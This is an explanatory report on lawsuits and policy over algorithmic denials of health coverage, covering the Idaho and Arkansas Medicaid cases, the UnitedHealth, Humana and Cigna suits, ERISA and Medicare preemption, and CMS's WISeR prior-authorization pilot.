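Patients can sue over algorithmic denials or cuts in care, and a lawsuit can make a state or an insurer explain its software to a judge. The main cases so far rely on law that doesn't specifically address AI: the constitutional right to due process, the procedure for adopting state regulations, and the terms of the plan itself. Two lawsuits against state Medicaid agencies stopped cuts in care. Patients have been suing UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna since 2023, but no judge has yet decided whether the denials were lawful.

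### Idaho: a budget formula built on bad data

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Each year the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets each participant's budget, which their care plan must fit within. In 2012, participants whose budgets had fallen sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and 16 of them later represented a class of about 3,600.

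Judge B. Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) explains how the tool worked. An assessor visited the participant and a guardian or relative, then ticked boxes on a form of about six pages. Software calculated a budget from the answers. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach the final amount. The formula was a list of prices for needs and did not use machine learning.

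The department had based those prices on 3,512 records. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures, such as a $24 million budget for one person. Only 733 records, about one in five, were usable. The department argued that the sample was still statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors probably meant there were unknown ones too.

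The department's own staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill wrote that "averages do not negate specifics." The same objection applies to a forecast like Ruth Alder's.

The department knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. A program manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the tool while the lawsuit continued. In earlier years, staff had reconsidered some of the tool's budgets by hand and raised 62% of them. The department then abolished that review.

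The remaining appeal was hard to win. A manager could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, and no regulation defined that phrase. The department did not explain its refusals. Hearing officers would not let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them to help.

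Winmill held that this violated due process. Medicaid benefits count as a form of property, so a state must follow a fair procedure before it reduces them. How much procedure is fair depends on what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, and what extra safeguards would cost the government. He found that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the department to file plans within 90 days to:

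- let participants see the parts of the scoring booklet they need and use them in an appeal;
- get a commitment from a suitable person to help each participant before confirming a cut;
- define "health and safety" and the evidence needed to prove it;
- improve the tool and test it regularly.

This is most of what the new AI clauses require of insurers, and Winmill derived it from the Constitution almost nine years before California's law took effect. He also required the state to find each person a helper, which most of those clauses do not.

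Participants gained most from the court's earlier orders. A preliminary injunction restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their levels before July 2011 and barred new cuts until the department could explain them properly. The court later extended the injunction to the whole class, an order that would restore over $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2015, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The parties settled the class claims, and National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists clearer budget notices and the right to copy the scoring booklet among the terms.

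Replacing the formula has proved much harder. The department considered another assessment tool, but the publisher would not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping it from them throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The group says on its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that Idaho still has no fair new system and that in 2024, 12 years into the case, the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who supervises compliance, to speed things up.

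### Arkansas: a formula adopted without proper notice

Arkansas Medicaid pays for attendants who help people with physical disabilities dress, bathe and do other daily tasks. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received. In 2016 the state switched to a formula that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a questionnaire, and the group largely determined the hours. The change affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer for the recipients, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that most went from about eight hours a day to about five. The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* alleged an average cut of 43%.

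In February 2017, a judge temporarily blocked Arkansas from reassessing the plaintiffs and cutting their hours. The state supreme court upheld the order that November (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). In May 2018, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled for the plaintiffs because the public notice that state law requires for new rules had not mentioned the nature or significance of the change from nurses to a formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the ruling barred it from using the formula for anyone in the state until it adopted the rule properly.

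That ground is weak because an agency can fix a defective announcement by making a better one. The department adopted an emergency rule within days and kept using the formula. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding 5 to 2 in 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The 2018 ruling did not decide whether the hours were adequate.

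The plaintiffs also wanted nurses to decide again, but a CMS official told the state that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. This is in tension with what CMS later told Medicare Advantage plans about assessing each patient individually. CMS had a reasonable concern, because two nurses may award different hours to the same person. But a state that uses a formula needs some way to correct it when it gets a person's needs wrong, and Arkansas seems to have had very little. A legislator said that 281 people had appealed their hours over two years and nine, about 3%, had succeeded. A disability rights lawyer told the newspaper that people could win only by showing inadequate notice or a mistake in what the nurse had recorded. If he was right, nobody could win by arguing that the formula gave too little.

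The case still forced the state to defend the formula publicly, and later in 2018 a legislative panel backed new rules for awarding care. But the 2017 order protected only the people who had sued. Everyone else had to wait until the 2018 ruling, which the emergency rule soon undercut.

### UnitedHealth and the promise that clinicians decide

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry.

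Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide how much care to cover, and threatened to fire employees who did not follow it. Medical Economics reported that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* puts the plaintiffs' alleged costs at up to $70,000.

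People must normally finish Medicare's four levels of appeal before they sue, and none of the patients suing UnitedHealth had done so. Judge John Tunheim excused them in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because they alleged that finishing was practically impossible. They said UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that got near the end, so no case produced the final decision a court could review. They also alleged that patients had to pay for care or go without it in the meantime, and that some got worse or died. Tunheim had to accept these allegations as true at that stage, so his ruling does not establish that they are true.

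The second obstacle was preemption. Medicare law displaces most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, and all seven of the patients' claims arose under state law. Tunheim dismissed five of them, including claims for insurance bad faith and unfair practices. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, which bars each side from undermining the deal.

Those two claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents told members that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on the care they receive. A claim that UnitedHealth acted unreasonably would have required the court to apply a state standard for how a plan must behave, and federal law already sets those standards. The court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept its promise just by reading the document and finding out who made the decisions.

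The contract claim is narrower than the public argument about nH Predict, because it covers only breaches of the plan documents, as Tunheim later confirmed. The patients do not have to prove that the software was inaccurate, and proving it would not be enough to win if physicians really made the decisions. If Ruth Alder's plan documents had not included a promise about who makes coverage decisions, she could not have brought this claim. An insurer could protect itself in future years by stating in its plan documents that software may assist its staff.

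UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict made coverage decisions. The 2025 ruling records the company as denying any use of the software, but it probably meant use in coverage decisions, because its later filings describe staff using nH Predict to plan care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which naviHealth's care coordinators, who number about 2,000, can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually and decides. UnitedHealth kept its promise if the process worked this way in practice, but if the medical directors mostly signed off on what the forecast implied, the court will have to decide whether that counts as making the decision.

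### What UnitedHealth must hand over

UnitedHealth wanted the court to settle that question first, for the named patients only, before the plaintiffs could investigate anything else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused (*Order*, 2025). If she had agreed, the company could have asked to end the case by showing that a physician signed each of a handful of denials, before the patients had a chance to look for a pattern across thousands.

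In March 2026 she ruled on the patients' requests for documents. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), UnitedHealth must produce:

- its policies and staff training on nursing home claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict;
- documents on how nH Predict works, why the company developed it, and whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgment;
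- any savings it projected on care after hospital stays when it bought naviHealth;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because she did not consider them relevant to a contract claim. The Idaho judges, who were examining whether a formula was reliable, insisted that people could see how the tool scored them. The Minnesota case is instead about who made the decisions. The patients may therefore learn a great deal about naviHealth's target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and still be unable to measure how often the forecasts were wrong. The documents may also stay confidential, and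 then other patients and regulators would see only what the parties quote in public filings.

The order originally required the documents by March 30. The judge later extended that deadline by a month, according to Hilton (2026) in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask it to certify a class, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have moved again, because in September Elkins extended an expert deadline by a month and asked the parties to propose changes to the rest of the schedule, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

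At the same hearing she let UnitedHealth add a new defense, the *filed-rate doctrine*, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted. The defense matters because one of the patients' methods for calculating their losses, set out in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), is the extra premium that members paid for a review by clinicians that they allegedly did not get. Medicare Advantage plans submit their prices to CMS in yearly bids, so UnitedHealth can argue that a court may not recalculate them. The patients objected that the company had raised the defense more than a year late, and cited an earlier Minnesota ruling that the doctrine does not protect a practice the insurer never disclosed to its regulator.

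The method of calculating damages makes a large difference to each patient. If a member paid $40 a month and the promised review was worth $5 of that, damages based on the review's value would be $60 for a year. A patient who paid $70,000 for nursing care would want ordinary contract damages instead, but those are harder to calculate for a class because the court would have to decide what each person's plan should have covered.

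### The suits against Humana and Cigna

naviHealth also worked for Humana, and patients brought a similar class action against that company, *Barrows v. Humana*, in federal court in Kentucky. Georgetown Law, which tracks health litigation, lists damages among its goals. Potter describes the facts as nearly identical and reported in September 2026 that Humana was still defending the case. The plaintiffs may find it harder to show how Humana used the tool, since the Senate investigation found no evidence of how much the company relied on predictive tools to deny requests.

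*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, concerns PxDx. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches without reviewing them individually, which Cigna disputes. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue, for reasons similar to Tunheim's. The plan terms said a medical director would decide medical necessity, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken those terms by leaving the decision to an algorithm.

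The similarity helps patients because a promise about who decides binds Cigna whether or not PxDx counts as AI. But most people with a PxDx denial have little reason to sue. Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test cost $350, and federal law on employer plans generally lets a patient recover the benefit but not compensation for the trouble, so a class action is the only practical way to bring such claims.

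### The Labor Department's case against UMR

A government agency can sue over denials even when no patient has the money or persistence to do so. In 2023 the Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that administers claims for more than 2,000 self-funded employer plans. It alleged that UMR had denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes, without considering whether a reasonable person with the patient's symptoms would have sought emergency care. It also alleged that UMR had for years denied claims for urine drug tests without checking whether the tests were medically necessary.

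UMR settled and agreed to pay about $20 million into the fund for enrollees that KFF describes. No court ruled on the allegations. The department relied on the plans' terms and the federal rules for handling claims. The case also reached people in self-funded plans, whom state AI clauses mostly cannot protect.

### How long the cases take and whom they help

The table lists the six cases and their results so far.

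| Case | Tool or practice | Legal ground | Result for patients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho) | Formula for yearly care budgets | Due process | Budgets restored; order to test the tool; no fair replacement yet | Sued 2012; special master 2024 |
| *Ledgerwood* (Arkansas) | Formula for hours of care | Defective public notice | Cuts blocked for plaintiffs, later a statewide bar until the state adopted a proper rule | Cuts 2016; statewide ruling 2018 |
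| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | nH Predict (alleged) | Plan's promise that clinicians decide | Access to internal documents; no compensation yet | Sued 2023; trial late 2027 at the earliest |
| *Barrows v. Humana* | nH Predict (alleged) | Similar to *Lokken* | None yet | Sued 2023; pending |
| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | PxDx | Plan terms on who decides | None yet | Sued 2023; pending |
| Labor Department v. UMR | Bulk denials (alleged) | Plan terms and federal claims rules | Compensation fund of about $20 million | Sued 2023; settled |

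In the two state cases, court orders stopped the cuts while the lawsuits continued, which helped the patients more than money years later would have. Private insurers are much less likely to face such orders, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process generally binds governments. Insurers also don't have to announce that they have bought a forecasting tool, the way a state must announce a rule.

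Litigation also usually costs far more than one patient can afford. By 2016 the Idaho court had awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 for four years' work. The department had to pay because federal civil rights law lets courts charge a losing government for the winner's legal fees. Groups such as the ACLU and Legal Aid can therefore bring these cases without charging their clients, but they can take only a few.

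Few patients appeal, but a class action can also help those who don't. The class proposed in *Lokken* covers only UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage members who have lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 14, 2019, so the plaintiffs will need a way to tell those denials from the company's others. Class members are also old and ill, and some may die before the case ends. The 2025 ruling lists Frank Chester Perry as a plaintiff, and court papers from February 2026 list his estate instead.

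Court review is especially likely to come too late for nursing home patients. The Idaho participants needed care every year, so a court could protect the next year's budget while it examined the current one. Alder's dispute begins with a notice on day 16 and concerns the weeks after day 18. By the time a judge could hear her case, she would have left the nursing home or paid for the stay herself.

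## Which health plans the rules reach

The type of coverage Ruth Alder has determines which rules her plan must follow, how she can appeal and what she could win in court. Suppose three of her neighbors, Maria Cole, Luis Diaz and Anne Evans, each break a hip at 60 and go to the same nursing home. One company runs all four patients' coverage and uses the same software to forecast their care, and because of the forecast it stops paying for each of them on day 18. They live in a state with an AI clause like Maryland's, which lets only physicians deny care and requires insurers to review their software every quarter.

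| | Alder | Cole | Diaz | Evans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | State-regulated policy he bought himself | Self-funded employer plan |
| People with this type | More than 30 million | Most of the 80 million in Medicaid and CHIP, the related program for children | About 49 million through employers, plus those who buy their own | About 100 million |
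| Who must make the first denial | Physician or other professional with relevant expertise | "An individual" with appropriate expertise | Physician | No specific federal rule |
| Does the state's AI clause apply? | Almost certainly not | Only if the state extends it to Medicaid plans | Yes | No |
| Appeal outside the plan | Outside reviewers, then judges | State hearing | Independent reviewer | Independent reviewer |

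MDLinx's *How a 52-year-old law meant to protect worker pensions* reports that 67% of people with employer coverage, roughly 100 million, are in self-funded plans. That leaves about 49 million whose employers buy insurance. The Medicaid total comes from Dallas Express' *June 2026 MACPAC Report Urges Transparent Monitoring Of Medicaid Work Rules* (2026). The Medicare Advantage figure is KFF's count of 52.8 million authorization decisions in 2024 divided by 1.7 decisions per enrollee. The groups overlap slightly because some people have both Medicare and Medicaid.

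### Self-funded plans and ERISA

Congress passed ERISA in 1974 after pension fund scandals and wanted employers to have uniform national standards, according to American Action Forum's *ERISA Preemption*. The statute displaces state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, except laws that regulate insurance. A state cannot treat a self-funded plan as an insurer to use that exception.

The company therefore has to follow the state's AI clause when it insures Diaz, but not when it administers the plan that Evans's employer pays for. Evans might still benefit indirectly. If the insurance commissioner inspected the software because of customers like Diaz and found a fault, the company would probably fix it for everyone. But the commissioner could order the fix only for the insured business.

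When Congress wrote these clauses, only about 6% of plans were self-insured, according to *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible*, an article by the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward. About two-thirds of covered workers are now in self-insured plans.

ERISA, which applies in place of state law, requires plans to give specific reasons for a denial and a "full and fair review" on appeal. Under the Department of Labor's claims regulation, whoever decides Evans's appeal cannot be the person who denied her claim or that person's subordinate, and cannot defer to the first decision. If the denial involved medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional. Evans can also get free copies of documents relevant to her claim, including those the plan produced while deciding it. These seem to include a forecast of her recovery, so she could probably see it, though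 not the database behind it.

The regulation does not require a clinician to make the first denial. The department could issue guidance to settle whether software alone may make it, as CMS did for Medicare Advantage. The guidance would cover about 100 million people, twice as many as have state-regulated employer insurance, and would not need a new statute.

ERISA's main weakness is that it limits what a patient can win. Suppose Evans needs 20 more days of nursing care at $400 a day. If she pays the $8,000 herself and wins in court, she gets it back, and the judge may award legal fees. If she cannot afford to stay, goes home on day 18 and falls, the plan owes her nothing for the injury, and there may be no nursing bill for it to reimburse. Most plans also reserve discretion to interpret their own terms, in which case a judge asks only whether the denial was reasonable.

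MDLinx's article retells a harsh example of this. Florence Corcoran's doctor wanted her in the hospital late in a high-risk pregnancy. The company that reviewed care for her employer's plan instead approved ten hours a day of home nursing, and the fetus died while no nurse was there. In 1992, a federal appeals court held that ERISA barred her family's wrongful death claim under Louisiana law.

The same limit on remedies applies to insured employer plans. If Diaz had his policy through a job, the AI clause would still bind his insurer, but the Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that patients in such plans cannot sue for damages over a denial under state law. He can sue under state law because he has an individual policy.

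ERISA also requires employers to act in enrollees' interest and monitor their vendors. An employer that ignored evidence of bulk automated denials might violate those duties, but KFF notes that enrollees have not yet won such suits over health plans. The Labor Department has had more success, including a settlement with UMR.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage has its own preemption clause, which has no general exception for insurance law. Since 2003, federal standards have displaced any state law "with respect to" these plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. Before that, many state laws applied unless they conflicted with a federal standard.

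CMS already regulates how plans make coverage decisions, so federal law almost certainly preempts a state law on who may deny Alder's care or how often her plan must test its software. The McCarran-Ferguson Act would not prevent this, because Medicare's preemption clause deals specifically with private insurance plans.

Alder loses less than Evans when state law does not apply, because Medicare's rules define her benefit, require an individual assessment and let her appeal quickly to an outside body. But she has no state regulator who can examine the forecasting tool, so she depends on CMS to do it.

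### Medicaid and the 2026 recommendations

Medicaid is a public benefit, so Cole can rely on the constitutional right to due process, as the plaintiffs did when they won the Idaho case. If her plan had already approved a longer stay, she can usually keep that coverage while she appeals, though she may have to repay the cost if she loses. The state also hires her plan, so the contract can set conditions on the plan's use of software.

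States have rarely used that power. MACPAC staff interviewed state agencies, plans, vendors and patient advocates, and Rogers and Jones report that no state had a formal system for overseeing automation in Medicaid prior authorization. Several states said they would notice a problem only if their denial figures changed markedly. One advocate described a coding error in a state's algorithm that had led to denials for many people. Some plans were reluctant to adopt automation because CMS had issued no Medicaid guidance and pointed them to its Medicare guidance instead.

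In June 2026 MACPAC made four recommendations:

- CMS should tell states and managed care plans that a person with appropriate expertise must make every denial on grounds of medical necessity, based on the individual patient, and that automation alone may not deny care.
- CMS should add the same requirement for an expert to its rules for fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays doctors directly. Those rules now have no equivalent.
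- CMS should show states how to use existing plan reviews and annual reports to oversee automation.
- States should amend their contracts so that plans disclose where they use automation and how they test and supervise it.

MACPAC counts partial approvals as denials, so if Cole's nursing home asked for 30 days and the software proposed 18, an expert would have to approve the cut.

The recommendations are advisory, and the two on human review would change little where a clinician already signs denials, as the plans and states that use automated decisions told MACPAC happens now. The Congressional Budget Office expects none of the four to affect federal Medicaid spending, which suggests that it does not expect many more approvals. Disclosure would probably add more than human review, because a state that knows which plans use a forecast can compare their denials with those of other plans. States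 can require disclosure without waiting for CMS.

### Regulating the software as a product

None of this helps Evans. In *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA* (forthcoming in the Michigan Law Review, 2027), Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, proposes that states regulate the software instead of the plan. Monahan (2026), also a law professor, reviews the proposal in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* and describes it as a form of product safety law, modeled on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates high-risk medical devices.

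Oliva's model Algorithm Validation Act would require vendors to validate a coverage algorithm before anyone could use it, and the state would monitor it afterward. Vendors would have to disclose enough for patients to appeal, and patients could sue. Oliva doubts that insurance commissioners are equipped to evaluate complex AI, so the act would have each state create an Algorithm Policy Office with data scientists, biostatisticians, health services researchers and civil rights lawyers. Hiring one of each would take ten times the staff that Colorado's legislature budgeted for the first year of its cross-sector act.

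Oliva responds to the complaint that this would stifle innovation by arguing that a law has succeeded if it makes a clinically unsound algorithm unprofitable. That argument is persuasive for a tool like nH Predict, which has no published evidence of accuracy, but less so for software that can only approve requests.

The argument that the act would avoid ERISA preemption is that it would apply to a product, whoever buys it. States tax insurers and license pharmacists, and Monahan points out that nobody seriously argues that ERISA displaces those laws just because benefit plans bear some of the cost. Supreme Court decisions give this argument some support. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the justices ruled 8 to 0 that Arkansas could make the companies that manage drug benefits reimburse pharmacies for at least what they paid for the drugs, according to American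 Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*. The law raised plans' costs but did not dictate their choices.

A coverage algorithm is harder to separate from the plan, because deciding claims is a central task of a benefit plan and a ban on unvalidated software would limit how the plan does it. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down several Oklahoma rules for drug benefit managers as applied to ERISA plans, even though the rules bound only the managers. The court reasoned that most plans cannot run drug benefits without them. A vendor could make the same argument about claims software. According to Murrello, in *SIIA 2025 Policy Re-Cap*, the self-insurance industry already describes some state limits on the insurance that self-funded employers buy against very large claims as a "back-door way" of regulating those employers' plans.

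The parts of Oliva's act face different risks of preemption. Testing before sale looks safest because the vendor does it before any plan is involved. Disclosure is riskier because the Supreme Court held in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016) that Vermont could not make a self-funded plan report its claims data. Courts have also invalidated much other state transparency regulation, according to *Data Transparency, ERISA Preemption, and Freedom of Contract*. The right to sue could fail if a patient used it to seek damages for a denial, since *Davila* blocks that.

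Insurers that build their own tools pose another difficulty. Cigna built PxDx, and UnitedHealth owns naviHealth. If the act covered only software that one company sells to another, an insurer could avoid the act by building its own. If it also covered internal tools, the state would be regulating the plan's administrator directly, which would weaken the argument that the act is ordinary product law.

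Product review would also miss some misuse. A vendor could validate a forecast for discharge planning, and a plan could then reward staff for ending stays on the forecast date. A state ban on that practice would regulate the plan's conduct, which Oliva's approach tries to avoid.

### How far the proposal would really reach

Oliva concedes that ERISA preemption is unpredictable and that courts could rule against her act. She argues that the act is easier to defend than the alternatives and that waiting for federal action is unrealistic. Even if courts ruled against it on ERISA, she contends, the act would cover government and church plans, Medicaid managed care, Medicare Advantage and insured employer plans, and would exclude only self-funded plans like Evans's.

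The claim looks sound for government, church and Medicaid plans, because ERISA exempts government plans and most church plans, and states control their Medicaid contracts. It is more doubtful for insured employer plans. A state can save a law from ERISA preemption for these plans by showing that the law regulates insurance, and the Supreme Court has said that such a law must be specifically directed at insurers. Oliva deliberately presents her act as consumer protection and directs it at software vendors. That helps her argue that ERISA does not apply, but it would weaken this defense if a court decided that ERISA did.

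Oliva's claim about Medicare Advantage is the weakest, because Medicare has a separate clause and winning on ERISA would not settle it. Her 2025 article accepted that states "generally can't regulate Medicare" (in the version republished as InsuranceNewsNet's *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*). She could argue that a product law does not specifically concern Medicare Advantage plans and that CMS has no standards for software developers. But CMS lets plans use any algorithm that complies with its coverage rules, so a state ban on an unvalidated one would take away a tool that federal rules permit. The appeals court in the Oklahoma case also held that Medicare law displaced one of the state's rules for drug plans, even though the rule applied to the managers. A court would probably treat a state algorithm law the same way if the vendor's customer were Alder's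 plan.

A vendor that wanted to sell one product everywhere might validate it, so Alder and Evans could benefit even if the law did not cover their plans. But a vendor might sell the validated version only where the law required validation.

### Review by the FDA

Oliva earlier favored federal review. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025) summarizes her argument that the FDA already has authority over coverage algorithms. The agency employs medical experts and already reviews clinical AI tools, and its rules would apply nationwide. Neither preemption clause would block federal review, so it could cover the software behind all four denials.

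The main question is whether a coverage algorithm is a medical device. Federal law defines a device largely by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. nH Predict estimates a patient's recovery, which resembles a clinical prediction, but its maker describes it as a guide to planning care. PxDx, which compares billing codes, looks much less like a device.

A 2016 statute makes Oliva's argument harder to defend because it excludes administrative support software for health care facilities from the definition of a device. Its examples of administrative support include predicting future use of care from past claims and the "determination of health benefit eligibility". Oliva could reply that an insurer is not a health care facility and that forecasting recovery is more than administration. She might win that argument over nH Predict, but the FDA would first have to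 claim the authority, and an administration that favors light regulation is unlikely to do so.

FDA review could also displace stricter state requirements, because federal device law preempts some state rules. A state that had set up Oliva's validation office might have to give up part of that office's work.

### Using contracts

Governments can avoid much of the preemption problem by setting conditions as customers. On September 16, 2026, Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced AI rules for the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which covers municipal employees. The two plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

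ERISA is not an obstacle because it exempts government plans, even those that fund their own claims. The state can also use its contracts to enforce the rules. Anthem processes the plans' claims and is taking back utilization review under a contract that Scanlon renewed after competitive bidding, as the Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller reported in 2026 in *Comptroller Sean Scanlon, Anthem, and Quantum Health Announce Continued Partnership*. A company that breaks the rules risks losing a large customer, which may deter it more than a $5,000 fine.

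The rules cover about 7% of the state's residents. Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar ones for all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). In December, Connecticut's insurance regulator also proposed that insurers test their AI continually and be able to halt its unauthorized actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Neither proposal would bind a self-funded private employer. Legislatures can also cover public employees by statute, as Washington's 2026 law does (PYMNTS, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*).

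The Federation of American Scientists argues that vendors often build to the highest standard that applies to them, so strict Medicaid contracts could shape products across the market. This is plausible for testing and audit logs, which are built into the software, but less likely for rules on staff targets or review times, which a company can easily set separately for each customer.

Evans's employer could use the same method by requiring its administrator to log how long reviewers spend on each file, ban targets tied to forecasts and let an outside clinician check a sample of denials. ERISA would not prevent this, and the duty to monitor vendors arguably encourages it. But the employer pays the claims, so wrongful denials save it money, and a small employer has little power to change a national insurer's standard contract.

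### Whether a cross-sector AI law would close the gap

A state cross-sector law would face the same barriers and could cover fewer employer plans than an AI clause. It has one advantage under ERISA, because a statute that also binds landlords and lenders is not aimed at benefit plans. But courts have held that ERISA overrides general state laws too when patients use them to challenge how a plan decided a claim. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), the Supreme Court held that ERISA overrode Mississippi's bad-faith law even though the plan was insured, because the law applied to contracts of every kind and so did not count as insurance regulation.

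An AI clause in the insurance code can qualify for ERISA's exception for insurance laws, so it still applies to the 49 million people in insured employer plans. A cross-sector law would not qualify, so if a court held that it relates to benefit plans, it could stop applying to those people as well as the 100 million in self-funded plans. Colorado's 2026 act avoids most of this dispute by exempting health plans.

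Only a federal law could bind all four plans, because ERISA and the Medicare clause displace state law but not other acts of Congress. One House bill, *H.R. 6356*, would ban discrimination by algorithms in many fields, require evaluations before a system is used and impact assessments afterward, and set rules for dealings between developers and deployers. If it covered health coverage decisions, Evans's plan would have to follow it. Diaz's insurer might be able to argue that state insurance law prevails under McCarran-Ferguson, unless Congress made clear that the new law applies to insurance. Like Colorado's 2024 act, the bill mainly targets discrimination, not errors that affect everyone equally. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

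## Medicare's own AI prior authorization pilot

CMS faces no preemption problem when it uses coverage algorithms in its own program. On January 1, 2026, it started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in which private vendors use AI and other software to review requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare. The pilot is due to run through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It affects an estimated 6.4 million people, nearly one in five of those in traditional Medicare, according to AARP, which represents older Americans.

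The pilot is a useful test of existing benefit law. CMS did not change what Medicare covers, and it requires a clinician to review every denial. CMS also chose the vendors and wrote their contracts, so it has far more control over them than a state regulator has over an insurer. But it pays the vendors a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to deny care.

### From request to decision

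CMS picked services it considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse. They include epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists arthroscopy for knee osteoarthritis. Published counts range from 13 to 41, probably because some group related procedures and others list them separately. In April 2026 CMS postponed two of the planned services, deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for spinal stenosis, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

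Each state has one vendor. Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give Paul Reed, an invented patient with traditional Medicare, a steroid injection for his back. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor can choose when the review takes place:

- She can ask first. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger Reed's life or health. An approval is valid for 120 days.
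- She can treat him first and send the bill. Medicare's payment contractor then holds the claim while the vendor reviews it. If she does not send the records within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim.

Before denying a request, the vendor must have a clinician review it against Medicare's coverage criteria. The doctor can resubmit a denied request as often as she likes, and she can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. But she cannot use Medicare's appeals process until a claim is denied, so she would have to give Reed the injection and bill for it, expecting a denial, before she could appeal.

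A doctor who submits at least ten requests and has at least 90% of them approved qualifies for an exemption from most of the prior authorization process for a year or more. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026.

### What the vendor earns

Medicare's ordinary contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. WISeR vendors earn money only from denials. For each denied request, CMS calculates the payment in four steps:

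1. It starts with a *regional benchmark*, which is roughly what Medicare usually pays in that area when a patient receives the service.
2. It subtracts the share of claims for that service that Medicare's contractors already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that vendors are not paid for savings Medicare was making anyway.
3. It takes 25% of the result.
4. It multiplies that by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's quality score, which reflects how accurate and timely its decisions are.

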